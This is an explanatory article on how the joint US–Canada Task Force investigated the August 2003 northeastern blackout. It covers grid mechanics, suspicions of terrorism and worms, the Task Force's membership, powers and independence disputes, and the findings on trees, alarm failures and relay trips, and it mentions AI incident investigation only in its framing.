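# The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force as a Model for Joint Investigation, from the 2003 Blackout to AI Incidents

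## What happened on 14 August 2003, and why was an attack suspected?

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force was a joint body of the American and Canadian governments that investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien ordered its creation the next day. It had three working groups. The Electric System group established how the blackout began and spread, the Nuclear group examined how nuclear plants behaved, and the Security group looked for signs that someone had caused the outage deliberately. The Task Force is a possible model for investigating AI incidents, because an AI system built in one country can do harm in another, and investigators may then face the same question of accident or attack.

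The power failed a few minutes after 4 p.m. Eastern time, on a calm, warm Thursday. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the outage covered an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load, or customer demand. The area included parts of Ontario and of eight US states: Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, New York, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Vermont. Some places in the United States had no power for four days. The Task Force had given the figure as two days in its *Interim Report* (2003). Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

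The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, according to an electricity consumers' group cited by the Task Force. Canada's national statistics office reported that gross domestic product fell by 0.7% in August, the country lost a net 18.9 million hours of work, and Ontario's manufacturers shipped C$2.3 billion less in goods than they otherwise would have.

### How a failure crosses a border in minutes

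Power stations produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage to 230,000 or more for long-distance lines, because less energy is lost as heat at high voltage, and other transformers lower it near the customers. North America has three grids, called interconnections, with only a few small links between them. The largest, the Eastern Interconnection, covers the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and Canada from Saskatchewan to the Atlantic. Its generators and lines on both sides of the border operate as a single system. The blackout hit the northeastern part, which accounted for about a tenth of the interconnection's load.

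Two constraints made the power grid hard to run. In 2003 nobody could store electricity cheaply in large quantities, so generators had to produce it at the instant customers used it. Operators also couldn't direct electricity along a chosen path, as a valve directs water through a pipe, except with devices too expensive for general use. Current divides among all the available paths, and more of it flows through those that impede it less.

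One power line failure can lead to others mainly because the failed line's power shifts to the lines that remain. Suppose three identical lines together carry 300 megawatts, 100 on each. If one line drops out, each of the other two immediately carries 150, whether or not it can bear the load. A heavily loaded line heats up, and its metal stretches and sags. If the line sags too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. Protective relays, which are devices that detect faults, then disconnect the line, and its power shifts to the remaining lines. That power crosses the border if the remaining paths run through Ontario.

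Generators can also disconnect from the grid. All the generators in an interconnection turn in step to produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and a large deviation can damage turbine blades. If the frequency falls very low, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding. Voltage can also collapse, and relays then disconnect customers or generators to prevent damage. In the worst case, the grid breaks into separate "islands", each with too much or too little generation for its own customers.

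Some of these problems develop over minutes and others within a few cycles (a few sixtieths of a second). On 14 August, after a longer period of trouble in Ohio, a 345,000-volt line there disconnected at 16:05:57. By 16:12 the Northeast and the neighbouring part of Canada had split into several islands, too quickly for any two governments to have consulted each other.

The industry's chief protection against such a cascade is a rule called the N-1 criterion. Operators must always run the system so that it would survive the loss of its most important single generator or line. After a loss, they must identify the next worst one and, within 30 minutes, make the system able to survive that too. The rule covers one loss at a time, and it works only if operators know what they have already lost.

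Operators depend on the control system, the computers through which they monitor and run the grid. One part, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from distant equipment and sends commands back. Another, the EMS (energy management system), helps operators judge the state of the network and adjust generation. A fault in these computers can be dangerous even if it damages no wires, because operators who cannot see a problem will not correct it.

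In 2003, about 140 control rooms balanced electricity generation against demand from minute to minute. Each did this for one territory, called a "control area", run by a single organisation. Above them, 18 reliability coordinators each monitored a wider region. FirstEnergy, a group of electric utilities, ran the control area in northern Ohio where the blackout began. Its coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, oversaw 37 control areas. American Electric Power ran the control area just to the south, under a different coordinator, PJM.

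The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) wrote the operating rules and checked whether companies followed them. The industry had set up this non-governmental body in 1968 in response to the 1965 northeastern blackout, and its ten member regional councils covered nearly all the electricity supply of the United States and Canada. Compliance was voluntary and relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. By 2003, industry restructuring had separated the ownership of power stations from the operation of power lines in many places, and NERC supported making the rules mandatory.

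### The reasons for suspecting an attack

The blackout came twenty-three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and al-Qaeda had since talked openly about economic targets. In a video of November 2002, Osama bin Laden urged followers to strike "the joints of the American economy". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Blackout and the Question of Homeland Security* (2003), a commentary written about 42 hours after the power failed, recalled that video and asked what an act of terrorism against infrastructure would look like. Its writers had argued since 2001 that the grid was an obvious target, so they were hardly neutral, but the question was fair. A saboteur disabling a power line could cause the same blackout as a tree touching one, and two days after the event nobody had explained why the failure of a line near Cleveland had cut power in New York.

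A recent warning also gave people in the energy industry a reason to think of terrorism when the power failed. In late July 2003, American and Canadian agencies had told the industry that al-Qaeda might try to attack oil production facilities, power plants or nuclear plants on the US east coast that summer. The Task Force described this information as general in nature. The warning concerned explosions, did not mention computers, and named no particular plant or date, so it was not much help in deciding whether terrorism had caused the blackout.

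The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) took a similar view of the wider danger. In *FBI Infrastructure Awareness*, Mefford (2003), a senior counterterrorism official at the bureau, told Congress on 4 September that al-Qaeda and other groups were known to have considered energy facilities as possible targets. Guerrillas in other countries routinely attacked power lines, and in 1986 the FBI had disrupted a plan by a splinter faction of an American environmental group to attack power plants in Arizona, California and Colorado. Yet the bureau had received no specific, credible threat against American power grids in the recent past. Suspicion rested on motive and precedent, and within days also on a claim of responsibility made in al-Qaeda's name.

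The grid could also be attacked through the computers that control it. Engineers had designed these SCADA systems to do a lot and to work well with other equipment, but had given little thought to security because many of the systems were supposed to stand alone. Companies later connected them to the internet, directly or through other networks, in some cases so that employees could monitor them remotely. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force cited the example of Slammer, an internet worm (a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help). In January 2003, Slammer knocked out monitoring computers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which was shut down at the time. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, the company in whose territory the August blackout began. NERC concluded that the worm had caused no outages but had blocked commands used to operate other utilities.

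A new worm called Blaster appeared on 11 August, three days before the blackout. CERT/CC (2003), the computer-emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, issued an advisory that day and revised it on each of the next three days. Blaster exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets one computer run a procedure on another. It made the victim's computer download and run a copy of the worm, and that computer then began scanning for others to infect. The flaw affected four versions of Windows, including those used on office computers and servers. It also let an outsider run any program on an unpatched computer with the highest privileges, so attackers could take control of one without using the worm.

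The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Blaster and the Great Blackout* that the Blaster worm affected more than a million Windows computers in the days after 11 August. He thought a direct attack on the grid was unlikely to succeed because the machines that control it are well protected and the connections among its parts are too complex and obscure for an attacker to exploit. But he thought a worm might let a small fault grow into a large one if it happened to disable peripheral computers at the wrong moment.

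Suspecting that the worm contributed to the blackout is different from suspecting sabotage, although both involve malicious software. CERT/CC's laboratory tests showed that Blaster could flood a Microsoft update site with traffic, and the advisory did not mention power companies. If the worm did contribute, its author may not have intended it to. An investigator who looked only for a planned terrorist attack could miss the worm's role, and so could an engineer who examined only the power lines and assumed the computers had worked. The timing was suggestive, but Blaster affected more than a million machines that week, so almost any large breakdown would have coincided with infections.

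Officials denied terrorism within hours, before any inquiry had begun. In *Remarks on the Power Blackout in Portions of North America*, Bush (2003) told reporters that evening that he thought he could "say for certain" that it was not a terrorist act, but that the cause had yet to be found. The two countries disagreed about the technical cause. *What Went Wrong?* (CBS News) reported that Canadian officials thought lightning had struck a power plant on the American side of the Niagara region, while some American officials would say only that the problem seemed to lie along the line between New York and Ontario. Both accounts had the wrong location, since the trouble had started in Ohio. They also show how easily two separate national inquiries might have reached different conclusions.

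### Chronology of the inquiry

The Task Force published its account of the causes just under fourteen weeks after the blackout, and its recommendations within eight months of it. It then continued for another two and a half years to follow up on the recommendations. Most of the dates for 2003 come from Natural Resources Canada's list of news releases, titled *Canada-U.S. Power System Outage*.

- 15 August 2003: Bush and Chrétien order the Task Force. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2003) gives its purpose as identifying the causes and seeking ways to prevent future outages. The chairs are Spencer Abraham, the US Secretary of Energy, and Herb Dhaliwal, Canada's Minister of Natural Resources.
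- 20 August 2003: Abraham and Dhaliwal meet in Detroit and agree on an outline for the investigation. By the account in The Electricity Forum's *Canada-U.S. Power System Outage Task Force Appointed*, the inquiry is to determine what happened and why nobody contained it, with the support of the three working groups.
- 27 August 2003: The chairs announce the members of the working groups. Ottawa announces the first meeting of the full Task Force a day later.
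- 12 September 2003: The Task Force releases a timeline of events, without yet assigning causes.
- 19 November 2003: The Interim Report sets out the causes.
- 5 April 2004: Abraham and Dhaliwal's successor, John Efford, release the Final Report, which revises the account of the causes and adds 46 recommendations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-Canada Task Force Presents Final Report on Blackout of August 2003* (2004) also announces a one-year extension of the Task Force's mandate, so that the two governments can see the recommendations carried out.
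- September 2006: The Task Force completes a report on the implementation of its recommendations. The two countries' energy ministers publish it on 3 October and dissolve the Task Force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Bodman and Minister of Natural Resources for Canada Lunn Release* (2006) calls this document a "final report" as well, but it is separate from the Final Report of April 2004.

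## How was the task force organised, and what powers did it have?

The Task Force had eight members, four from each country, all of whom already headed a government department or a regulator. Abraham and Dhaliwal were the co-chairs. The other American members were Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security; Pat Wood, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the economic regulator of the electricity industry; and Nils Diaz, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The other Canadian members were John Manley, finance minister and deputy prime minister; Linda Keen, head of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission; and Kenneth Vollman, chairman of the National Energy Board, the country's energy regulator. After Paul Martin became Canada's prime minister in December 2003, about halfway through the inquiry, Efford replaced Dhaliwal and Anne McLellan replaced Manley.

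Two coordinators managed the work from week to week. Jimmy Glotfelty directed the US Energy Department's office for electricity transmission, and Nawal Kamel advised the deputy minister at Natural Resources Canada. They held frequent conference calls, briefed their ministers and sent them weekly summaries. The three Working Groups sat below the coordinators, and the investigative teams that collected and analysed the evidence sat below the Working Groups. The two governments set up this structure in the twelve days after they ordered the inquiry, rather than using a standing framework.

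### Who sat on the working groups

The member lists in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's Final Report total 57 seats, including the co-chairs. Four people sat on both the electric and nuclear groups.

| Working Group | Co-chairs | US seats | Canadian seats | Where the other members came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric System | David Meyer (US Energy Department), Alison Silverstein (FERC), Thomas Rusnov (Natural Resources Canada) | 13 | 4 | Mostly state utility regulators and energy officials, with two utilities and a national laboratory |
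| Nuclear | Nils Diaz and Linda Keen, the heads of the two nuclear regulators | 12 | 5 | Regulators' staff, state radiation and utility officials, a reactor operator, a university engineer |
| Security | Robert Liscouski (US Homeland Security), William Elliott (Canada's Privy Council Office) | 15 | 8 | Police, intelligence services, and federal, state and provincial security officials |

The two countries were equals on the Task Force itself, but Americans held 40 of the 57 seats on its working groups. Most of that gap arose because the blackout hit eight states but only one province. Each of the eight states had a member on every group, and Indiana, which lay outside the blackout area, had a seat on the Electric System Working Group. Ontario had five seats in all. Excluding the state and Ontario seats, the split between Washington and Ottawa was closer, at 15 to 12. The imbalance was greatest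 on the Electric System Working Group, which had the most to work out and only four Canadians among its 17 members.

The Security Working Group's membership was quite different from that of the other groups, and included police and intelligence officials. The FBI sent the heads of its computer-intrusion section and of a section for special technologies. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force, sent the officer in charge of its technological crime branch. Two members came from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, one of them a chief of counter-intelligence, and another was responsible for computer security at the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency. Homeland Security and the White House were also represented. In an interview on CNN's *Congress Begins Investigation Of The Northeast Blackout* (2003), Abraham said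 that Ridge and Manley headed this group, but the published list gives the co-chairs as Liscouski and Elliott, who were officials and not ministers.

Power companies had seats on the electric and nuclear groups but not on the security group. The electric group included David Barrie, a senior vice president of Hydro One, which ran high-voltage lines in Ontario, and Kenneth Haase, who held a similar post at the New York Power Authority. The nuclear group included Duncan Hawthorne, chief executive of Bruce Power, an Ontario reactor operator. Krane and Foss (2003) noted in *U.S.-Canada blackout task force takes shape*, an Associated Press report, that some members represented companies involved in the blackout. They also reported that FirstEnergy, its coordinator the Midwest Independent System Operator, and the owner of Michigan lines that had failed had no representatives. The organisers had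 evidently tried to keep out the companies most likely to be blamed, while accepting people from companies that had only lost power.

### How findings reached the ministers

The co-chairs of each Working Group drew up assignments for the investigative teams. The electric team was by far the largest. It combined staff from US federal agencies, the Energy Department's national laboratories, Canada's National Energy Board, NERC and the electricity industry of both countries. It split into at least eleven smaller groups, each covering a subject such as the sequence of events, computer modelling, generators, tree-trimming or compliance with NERC's rules. About 40 people worked on the modelling at some point. The nuclear and security investigators had their own teams, and the security team had six sub-teams.

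Liaisons from the nuclear and security teams worked closely with the electrical engineers because the same evidence could matter to more than one group. If a control room computer stopped working, the engineers had to establish what the operators could no longer see, and the security team had to ask whether somebody had tampered with the computer. Each team needed the other's findings to answer its own question well.

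The groups kept in touch mainly by telephone. During part of the first phase, when the inquiry was establishing the causes, the leaders of the electric investigation held a daily conference call. Each Working Group had a weekly call in which the investigators updated its members, and the members met in person to review drafts. This suited the members, who were state commissioners and senior officials with other jobs. It also meant that most of them learned about the evidence from the investigators' summaries.

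The teams' findings went into one combined report, and the Task Force and the investigation's co-chairs decided when it was complete and fit to publish. According to *Remarks by Secretary of Energy Spencer Abraham* (2003), the Task Force voted unanimously on 18 November to accept the groups' findings, and the Interim Report came out the next day. Issuing a single report prevented a repeat of August, when officials in the two capitals had offered different explanations within hours of each other. The nuclear chapter of the Final Report was a partial exception, since it gave the American and Canadian findings separately, with each country's regulators covering their own plants.

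### Legal powers on each side of the border

Only the American side of the inquiry could compel people to cooperate, and that power belonged to the Energy Secretary and his department rather than to the joint Task Force. Abraham ordered his department to investigate under two 1974 statutes, section 11 of the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act and section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained, these allow the Secretary to collect whatever energy information he considers necessary for making energy policy. At reasonable times and in a reasonable manner, his staff may inspect energy facilities and business premises, take samples of fuel, inspect and copy records, and question people.

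In Canada the Task Force was a non-statutory advisory body without independent legal personality, meaning that it could not itself hold legal rights or powers. It could not compel witnesses or evidence, search premises or seize anything. It relied on voluntary disclosure, so a Canadian company could have withheld its records.

The difference seems to have caused few problems with the main Canadian companies. Investigators interviewed staff at Hydro One and at Ontario's electricity market operator, though later than their American counterparts. Hydro One's recording instruments became one of the best sources on the later, fastest part of the blackout. The team studying that part tried to match events elsewhere on the grid to the power flows, voltages and frequencies the instruments had recorded. Hydro One had reasons to help that another company might lack, since it had lost power through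 a failure that began in Ohio and one of its executives sat on the Working Group.

The worst gap in the evidence concerned generators. The team studying them sent the owners a long list of questions during the first phase but did not get most of the answers until the second. Many owners said little about why their units had disconnected. Several seconds can pass between a generator detecting a problem and ceasing to feed power into the grid, and in some cases the team could not tell which moment a reported time referred to. The Task Force conceded that no one may ever fully determine what happened to all the generators. It did not separate American owners from Canadian ones, so readers cannot tell whether compulsory powers made owners more forthcoming. But the blackout covered eight states, so at least some of the unhelpful owners were very likely American. If so, the Energy Department either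 did not use its powers on them or used them without getting the missing information.

NERC gave the inquiry another way to obtain evidence, though it had no legal force. NERC could not make companies follow its rules, but on 22 August it wrote to the reliability coordinators, who dealt with the control rooms every day, and told them what to collect. This was eight days after the blackout, and no members of the Working Groups had yet been announced. Unlike the Energy Department's powers, NERC's network also extended across the border.

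### One store of evidence, and an agreement to keep quiet

ACHR News' *U.S.-Canadian Task Force Studies Blackout* dated the official start of the investigation to 20 August, just before Abraham and Dhaliwal met the press. However, investigators affiliated with the US Energy Department had begun interviewing control-room operators the day before, at the organisations most directly involved in the first stages of the outage. They asked what the operators had seen and known at important moments, what they had done, and why.

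On 22 and 26 August, NERC requested logs from the control systems, including alarm logs; operators' own logs and transcripts; data from the devices that record electrical faults; and details of every line and generator that had disconnected. On 15 September, it also asked FirstEnergy for studies going back to 1990 of how well the company's system could maintain voltage. The investigators held three conferences with the operators and main utilities between August and October to clarify what the data meant and fill the gaps.

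All this went into a single electronic store at NERC's headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey. The store grew to more than 10,000 files and 20 gigabytes, including thousands of transcripts, graphs and reports. The analysts could all draw on the same validated records, so the electric team didn't end up with different versions of events for Ohio and Ontario.

A company that had given something to either the Energy Department or NERC did not have to submit it to the other. The rule was probably welcome, since an executive at a Michigan transmission company told Krane and Foss that e-mails were arriving every day from different groups looking for information. But FERC and regional regulators were also sending requests, and the rule, as the Task Force described it, covered only the Department and NERC.

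Everyone on the Working Groups and investigative teams signed a confidentiality agreement. They promised to protect the data and to make no independent or premature statements, to journalists or the public, about the activities or conclusions of their group or the Task Force. Data protection mattered because companies were handing over recordings of their own staff's mistakes and material on their computer security, and in Canada they could have refused if they had expected leaks. The ban on comment did less to protect the companies, but it stopped investigators from spreading half-tested theories. It also left the two governments in charge of what the public heard until November.

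The task force worked mostly in secret, according to a press report from autumn 2003 summarised by the security consultancy OODA Loop, and the Energy Department declined to comment. Several task force members nevertheless told the reporter that the inquiry had by then analysed more than a dozen possible causes.

The second phase, in which the Task Force developed its recommendations, was far more open. Members of all three Working Groups took part in public forums in Cleveland, New York and Toronto in December 2003. The electric group also held technical conferences in Philadelphia and Toronto, and the nuclear group held a public meeting in Maryland. The Task Force posted verbatim transcripts of the forums and conferences online, along with the written comments it received, including some from FirstEnergy. Outsiders could therefore dispute the findings before the Final Report, but they could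 not check them against the records in Princeton because the confidentiality rules stayed in force.

### The dispute over independence

Critics attacked the inquiry's independence before it had produced anything. On 20 August, Wenonah Hauter, who ran the energy programme at the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, accused the Energy Department of trying to protect the utilities (Hauter, 2003, *Independent Task Force Should Investigate Blackout; Public Should Not Trust DOE-Led Team*). She already thought FirstEnergy was the likely culprit, and pointed out that its chief operating officer had raised more than $100,000 for Bush's previous campaign and its chairman had co-hosted a $600,000 fundraiser that June. The Department had also sat with FirstEnergy on Vice President Cheney's energy task force. Hauter predicted that an inquiry led by the Department would yield only "secrecy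 and subterfuge", and wanted an independent body that included consumer organisations, state utility commissioners, FERC and outside experts.

In reply, Abraham promised Congress in September that the Task Force would follow the facts where they led. His deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, assured senators at a hearing that month that it would not sacrifice quality for speed (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Keeping the Lights On*, 2004). McSlarrow also hoped to have conclusions and recommendations within weeks rather than months, but the recommendations took until the following April. Senator George Voinovich of Ohio, who chaired the hearing, said he was confident that the Task Force would establish who was responsible.

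The Interim Report is better evidence than any of these assurances that the administration was not shielding a donor. Abraham announced in November that FirstEnergy had failed to observe at least four of NERC's standards and that the Midwest Independent System Operator had failed to observe two. He listed FirstEnergy's failures in detail, from trees touching its lines to operators who did not know that their alarms had stopped working. Hauter's complaint about membership is stronger, because the state commissioners and FERC got seats but no consumer organisation did. Consumer advocates had warned that a team with so many utility people might easily conclude that customers should simply pay for the repairs through their bills.

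John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had a different worry. NERC had started investigating as soon as the power failed, but on 19 August Abraham told reporters that there needed to be "one ultimate finding" and that NERC would give up its independent probe and work with the Task Force. In a letter to Abraham, Dingell (2003) objected that the Energy Department was supporting electricity legislation that some in Congress wanted to finish within a month. The inquiry's conclusions and their timing would affect that bill. Dingell asked for two complete, parallel investigations, one by the Department and one by NERC.

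Two inquiries could have checked each other, but both would have needed the same records from the same control rooms. NERC was also an odd choice for the independent inquiry, because it was the industry's own body and had written the rules that FirstEnergy broke. Any serious account of the blackout had to consider whether those rules were good enough and whether NERC had properly supervised compliance with them.

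Under the joint arrangement, NERC collected much of the evidence, kept it at its own headquarters and supplied some of the people who analysed it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force was open about how this worked, including some uncomfortable details. The team assigned to look for violations of NERC's standards, and to assess whether those standards were sufficient, consisted entirely of experienced participants in NERC's own compliance and auditing programme. Managers from the three NERC regions hit by the blackout guided the modellers, who started from a model and data supplied by FirstEnergy and tested them against actual conditions on the day. In the second phase, people from the Midwest Independent System Operator joined the team simulating the spread of the blackout, although the Interim Report had already found fault with their organisation. The Final Report does not name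 the hundreds of specialists who did this work, so readers cannot check who had worked for whom.

NERC gave its own account in May 2004, at a meeting recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Grid Stability and Offsite Power Issues* (2004). David Nevius, a senior vice president, said NERC had put its investigation under a steering group of executives from power systems not directly involved in the failure. Hundreds of experts from both countries had come forward. Nevius added that the industry had provided all the people and data NERC requested, which is hard to reconcile with what the Task Force had written about the generator owners a month earlier.

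NERC could also point to its own conclusions, which its trustees had approved in February, as evidence that it was not trying to clear itself. In them, it admitted that its compliance monitoring had been inadequate to catch violations before they led to a blackout, and that problems identified after earlier large blackouts, including poor tree-trimming and operator training, had recurred. There was also a practical argument for involving NERC, since the people who could make sense of the blackout data mostly worked for power companies, regional operators or NERC itself. Abraham told CNN that the American part of the blackout area alone had 34,000 miles of transmission lines, and that thousands of events had taken place in about nine seconds.

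Still, not every admission hurt NERC. It had wanted mandatory rules for some time, and Nevius told the nuclear regulators that the blackout would not have happened if Congress had passed the necessary legislation two years earlier. A finding that companies had broken sound but unenforceable rules supported NERC's case for stronger powers. A finding that an industry body should not police the industry at all would have been more threatening. Cooper (2003), in *The Federal Response To The 2003 Blackout*, argued this to the Senate on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, saying that moving from voluntary to mandatory self-regulation would miss the point because self-regulation itself was the problem.

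The Task Force partly shared this view. Its second recommendation, as listed in the Department of Energy's *Blackout Final Implementation Report*, was that NERC and its regional councils should be funded through a mechanism approved by regulators, to ensure their independence from the parties they oversaw. This suggests that the Task Force did not consider NERC independent enough already. NERC (2006) later praised the whole arrangement as a "stellar international public-private partnership", but its own interest in the arrangement makes this praise weaker evidence.

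The Energy Department also had a preferred remedy from the start. Two months before the Interim Report, McSlarrow told the Senate that the administration had supported mandatory reliability standards since Bush's first days in office. The Task Force then made mandatory standards its foremost recommendation. The inquiry was therefore less independent in its recommendations than in its findings about Ohio, where investigators could check logs, recordings and trees against one another. This does not make the recommendation wrong, and many people with no stake in the matter agreed with it. The Task Force also used the work of other bodies studying the blackout, including the utility commissions of Ohio and Michigan, but these two were not wholly separate from it because their heads sat on its electric group.

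The ministers had also set the scope of the investigation. CBS News' *Capitol Hill Spotlight On Blackout* reported that Abraham described a "narrowly focused investigation" to Congress in September, and an unnamed official had told the Associated Press that investigators would concentrate on the direct cause and leave aside trends such as deregulation. Public Citizen took up deregulation in *Report Fails to Identify Real Cause of 2003 Blackout* (Hauter, 2004), which acknowledged that the Task Force had blamed FirstEnergy and the lack of enforceable rules, but called deregulation the real cause. No analysis of the control-room data could have settled whether that was right. The narrow scope did let investigators answer their question in about three months.

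The electricity industry had no evident interest in hiding an attack from the Security Working Group. If anything, it stood to gain from a finding of sabotage, which would have shifted the blame from untrimmed trees to a criminal. The pressure on the group came instead from the two governments, which had already told the public that there was no sign of terrorism. When CNN asked Abraham on 3 September how he could rule out terrorism without knowing what had triggered the blackout, he replied that Homeland Security, the FBI and other agencies in both countries had found no evidence of intentional action, and that the security group was looking into it "just to double-check". Homeland Security itself supplied one of the group's co-chairs, and the FBI two of its members.

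## How did the electric-system and nuclear groups find the cause?

The Electric System Working Group found that FirstEnergy had lost three major power lines to untrimmed trees within 36 minutes, and that a software fault had kept its operators from noticing. The Nuclear Working Group concluded that the blackout had caused that afternoon's reactor shutdowns and that the reactors had not started it. The investigators reached these findings by putting the events in order, testing possible causes on a computer model of the grid, and tracing each failure back to whatever had made it possible.

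### Putting more than 800 events in order

The investigators had plenty of facts from the interviews that began on 19 August and the records NERC collected from control rooms, but the times did not come from a common clock. They had to put more than 800 events in order, many of them lines and generators disconnecting automatically, or "tripping". According to NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), each team built the sequence for one geographic area, with help from engineers who knew the local equipment. The teams then used a database to help reconcile the conflicting times.

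Some clocks were badly wrong, so the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force had to move the times on American Electric Power's telephone recordings forward by an hour and those on the Midwest Independent System Operator's forward by 53 minutes. Errors of even a few seconds could mislead. The Perry nuclear plant's generator disconnected before its reactor shut down, but the plant's records put the shutdown at 16:10:25, 17 seconds before the grid records showed the generator disconnecting. Northern Ohio separated from Pennsylvania during those 17 seconds, so anyone who trusted the plant's clock might have thought that Perry's shutdown helped to cause the split. The Task Force later recommended making synchronised recorders compulsory.

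### Testing possible causes

The investigators' model calculated how much power each line carried, given the demand, the generators running and the layout of the network. Its results were close to FirstEnergy's measurements for 15:05, just before the first of the company's important lines failed. The investigators then used the model to simulate the loss of a single line or generator. They found that the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 such losses, including that of the line about to fail.

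This result ruled out large power transfers across the region, low voltages earlier in the day, frequency variations and out-of-service power stations as direct causes, because the grid still met the N-1 criterion with all of them present.

The investigators used root cause analysis for what happened after 15:05. They proposed a cause for a failure, then asked whether the failure could have happened without it. If so, they dropped the proposed cause; otherwise, they looked for what had caused it and repeated the test. The Task Force also tied the word "cause" to the organisations responsible for anticipating and dealing with trouble, so a failure to prepare for a hot afternoon could be a cause of the blackout, but the hot afternoon itself could not.

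The Hanna–Juniper line, for example, failed at 15:32, when a tree-trimming crew working nearby saw it touch a tree. The line was carrying 88% of its rated power, so it was not overloaded, and without the tree it would have stayed in service at that moment. Heat and extra current had made it sag, but engineers design lines to sag, and companies are supposed to keep the space below them clear. FirstEnergy had the legal right to cut the tree down, but it cleared its routes on a five-year cycle, and the crew that saw the contact was still three spans away. The groups therefore traced the failure to FirstEnergy's management of trees.

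The investigators also had to show that losing the Hanna–Juniper line contributed to the blackout. In the model, no line in the area exceeded its normal rating until both Hanna–Juniper and the line that failed before it were out of service. The load on the next line to fail then jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating.

The investigators used the same test to reject another tree contact as an electrical cause. At 14:02 a tree had disconnected the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, but in the model this made no difference to the loads on FirstEnergy's lines. Losing the line still mattered indirectly, because it disrupted the software that the Midwest operator used to monitor FirstEnergy.

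The alarm failure is harder to test this way, because a model can't predict what people would have done with better information. The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted the blackout. But FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for emergencies and could disconnect few customers remotely. They cut nobody off, even after they realised at about 15:45 that they were in trouble. The Task Force also wrote that by 15:46 it might already have been too late, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Working alarms would probably have prevented the blackout by giving the operators most of an hour's extra warning, but nobody could demonstrate this as firmly as the effect of a lost line.

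### From a disabled tool to the cascade

The trouble began at the Midwest operator, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, which used a program called a state estimator to work out conditions across the network from incomplete measurements. At about 12:15 the program produced a result with too large an error, because its data did not show that a line in Indiana was out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes (at 12:40, according to IT World Canada) and fixed the problem by 13:00, but then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

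Staff noticed this at about 14:40, but the program failed again, this time because it still treated the Stuart–Atlanta line as working. An operator wrongly confirmed that the line was working. Staff did not get a good result until 15:41, and the program was not running normally again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. For most of the afternoon, the organisation meant to warn FirstEnergy could not calculate what the next failure would do.

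At 13:31 FirstEnergy lost Eastlake 5, a large generating unit on Lake Erie. The unit had been an important source of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that maintains voltage and does not travel far along heavily loaded lines. Its loss did not start the blackout. But in the model, if Eastlake 5 had still been running when the first major line failed at 15:05, whatever failed next would not have caused an overload above emergency limits.

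FirstEnergy's alarms stopped after 14:14. At 14:27 its Star–South Canton line touched a tree, disconnected and automatically reconnected. American Electric Power, which owned the other end of the line, called five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and took no action. They then lost three 345,000-volt lines without knowing it.

| Line | Final disconnection | Load as a share of emergency rating | Evidence that a tree was responsible |
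|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% | Relay data typical of a tree contact, and burn marks almost 36 feet up a felled tree at the spot |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% | A tree-trimming crew saw it happen |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% | Charred limbs, stripped bark and disturbed soil at the spot indicated by fault recorders |

Burn marks can be old, so the investigators checked the lines' histories. They found no earlier sustained outage caused by trees on any of the three lines since the start of 2001.

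Each loss pushed more power onto the rest of the network, including smaller 138,000-volt lines that began to fail at 15:39. American Electric Power and its coordinator, PJM, saw that Star–South Canton was overloaded and tried to cut power sales across the region by 350 megawatts. The cut would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Meanwhile, staff at the Perry plant were calling FirstEnergy about voltage spikes. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the company's computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." Fourteen minutes later, the control room operators still thought the main problem was elsewhere, and that American Electric Power "must have lost some major stuff".

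The last chance to stop the blackout passed at 16:05:57, when the Sammis–Star line disconnected. No tree had touched this line. Its protective relay divided the voltage by the current to calculate a quantity called apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the apparent impedance falls sharply. A severe overload can have the same effect. For instance, if the voltage drops by 10% and the current rises by half, the apparent impedance falls to 60% of its former value (0.9 divided by 1.5). The relay was set to guard against faults well beyond the end of its own line, and it disconnected a working line because it could not distinguish the overload from a distant short circuit.

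Relays cut another thirteen important lines in the same way over the next five minutes. The investigators thought that without these relay settings the overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, perhaps long enough for someone to act. Instead, by 16:10:39 northern Ohio and eastern Michigan had lost most of their supply from the south and west. Power surged towards them around the other side of Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and relays cut the lines along that route too.

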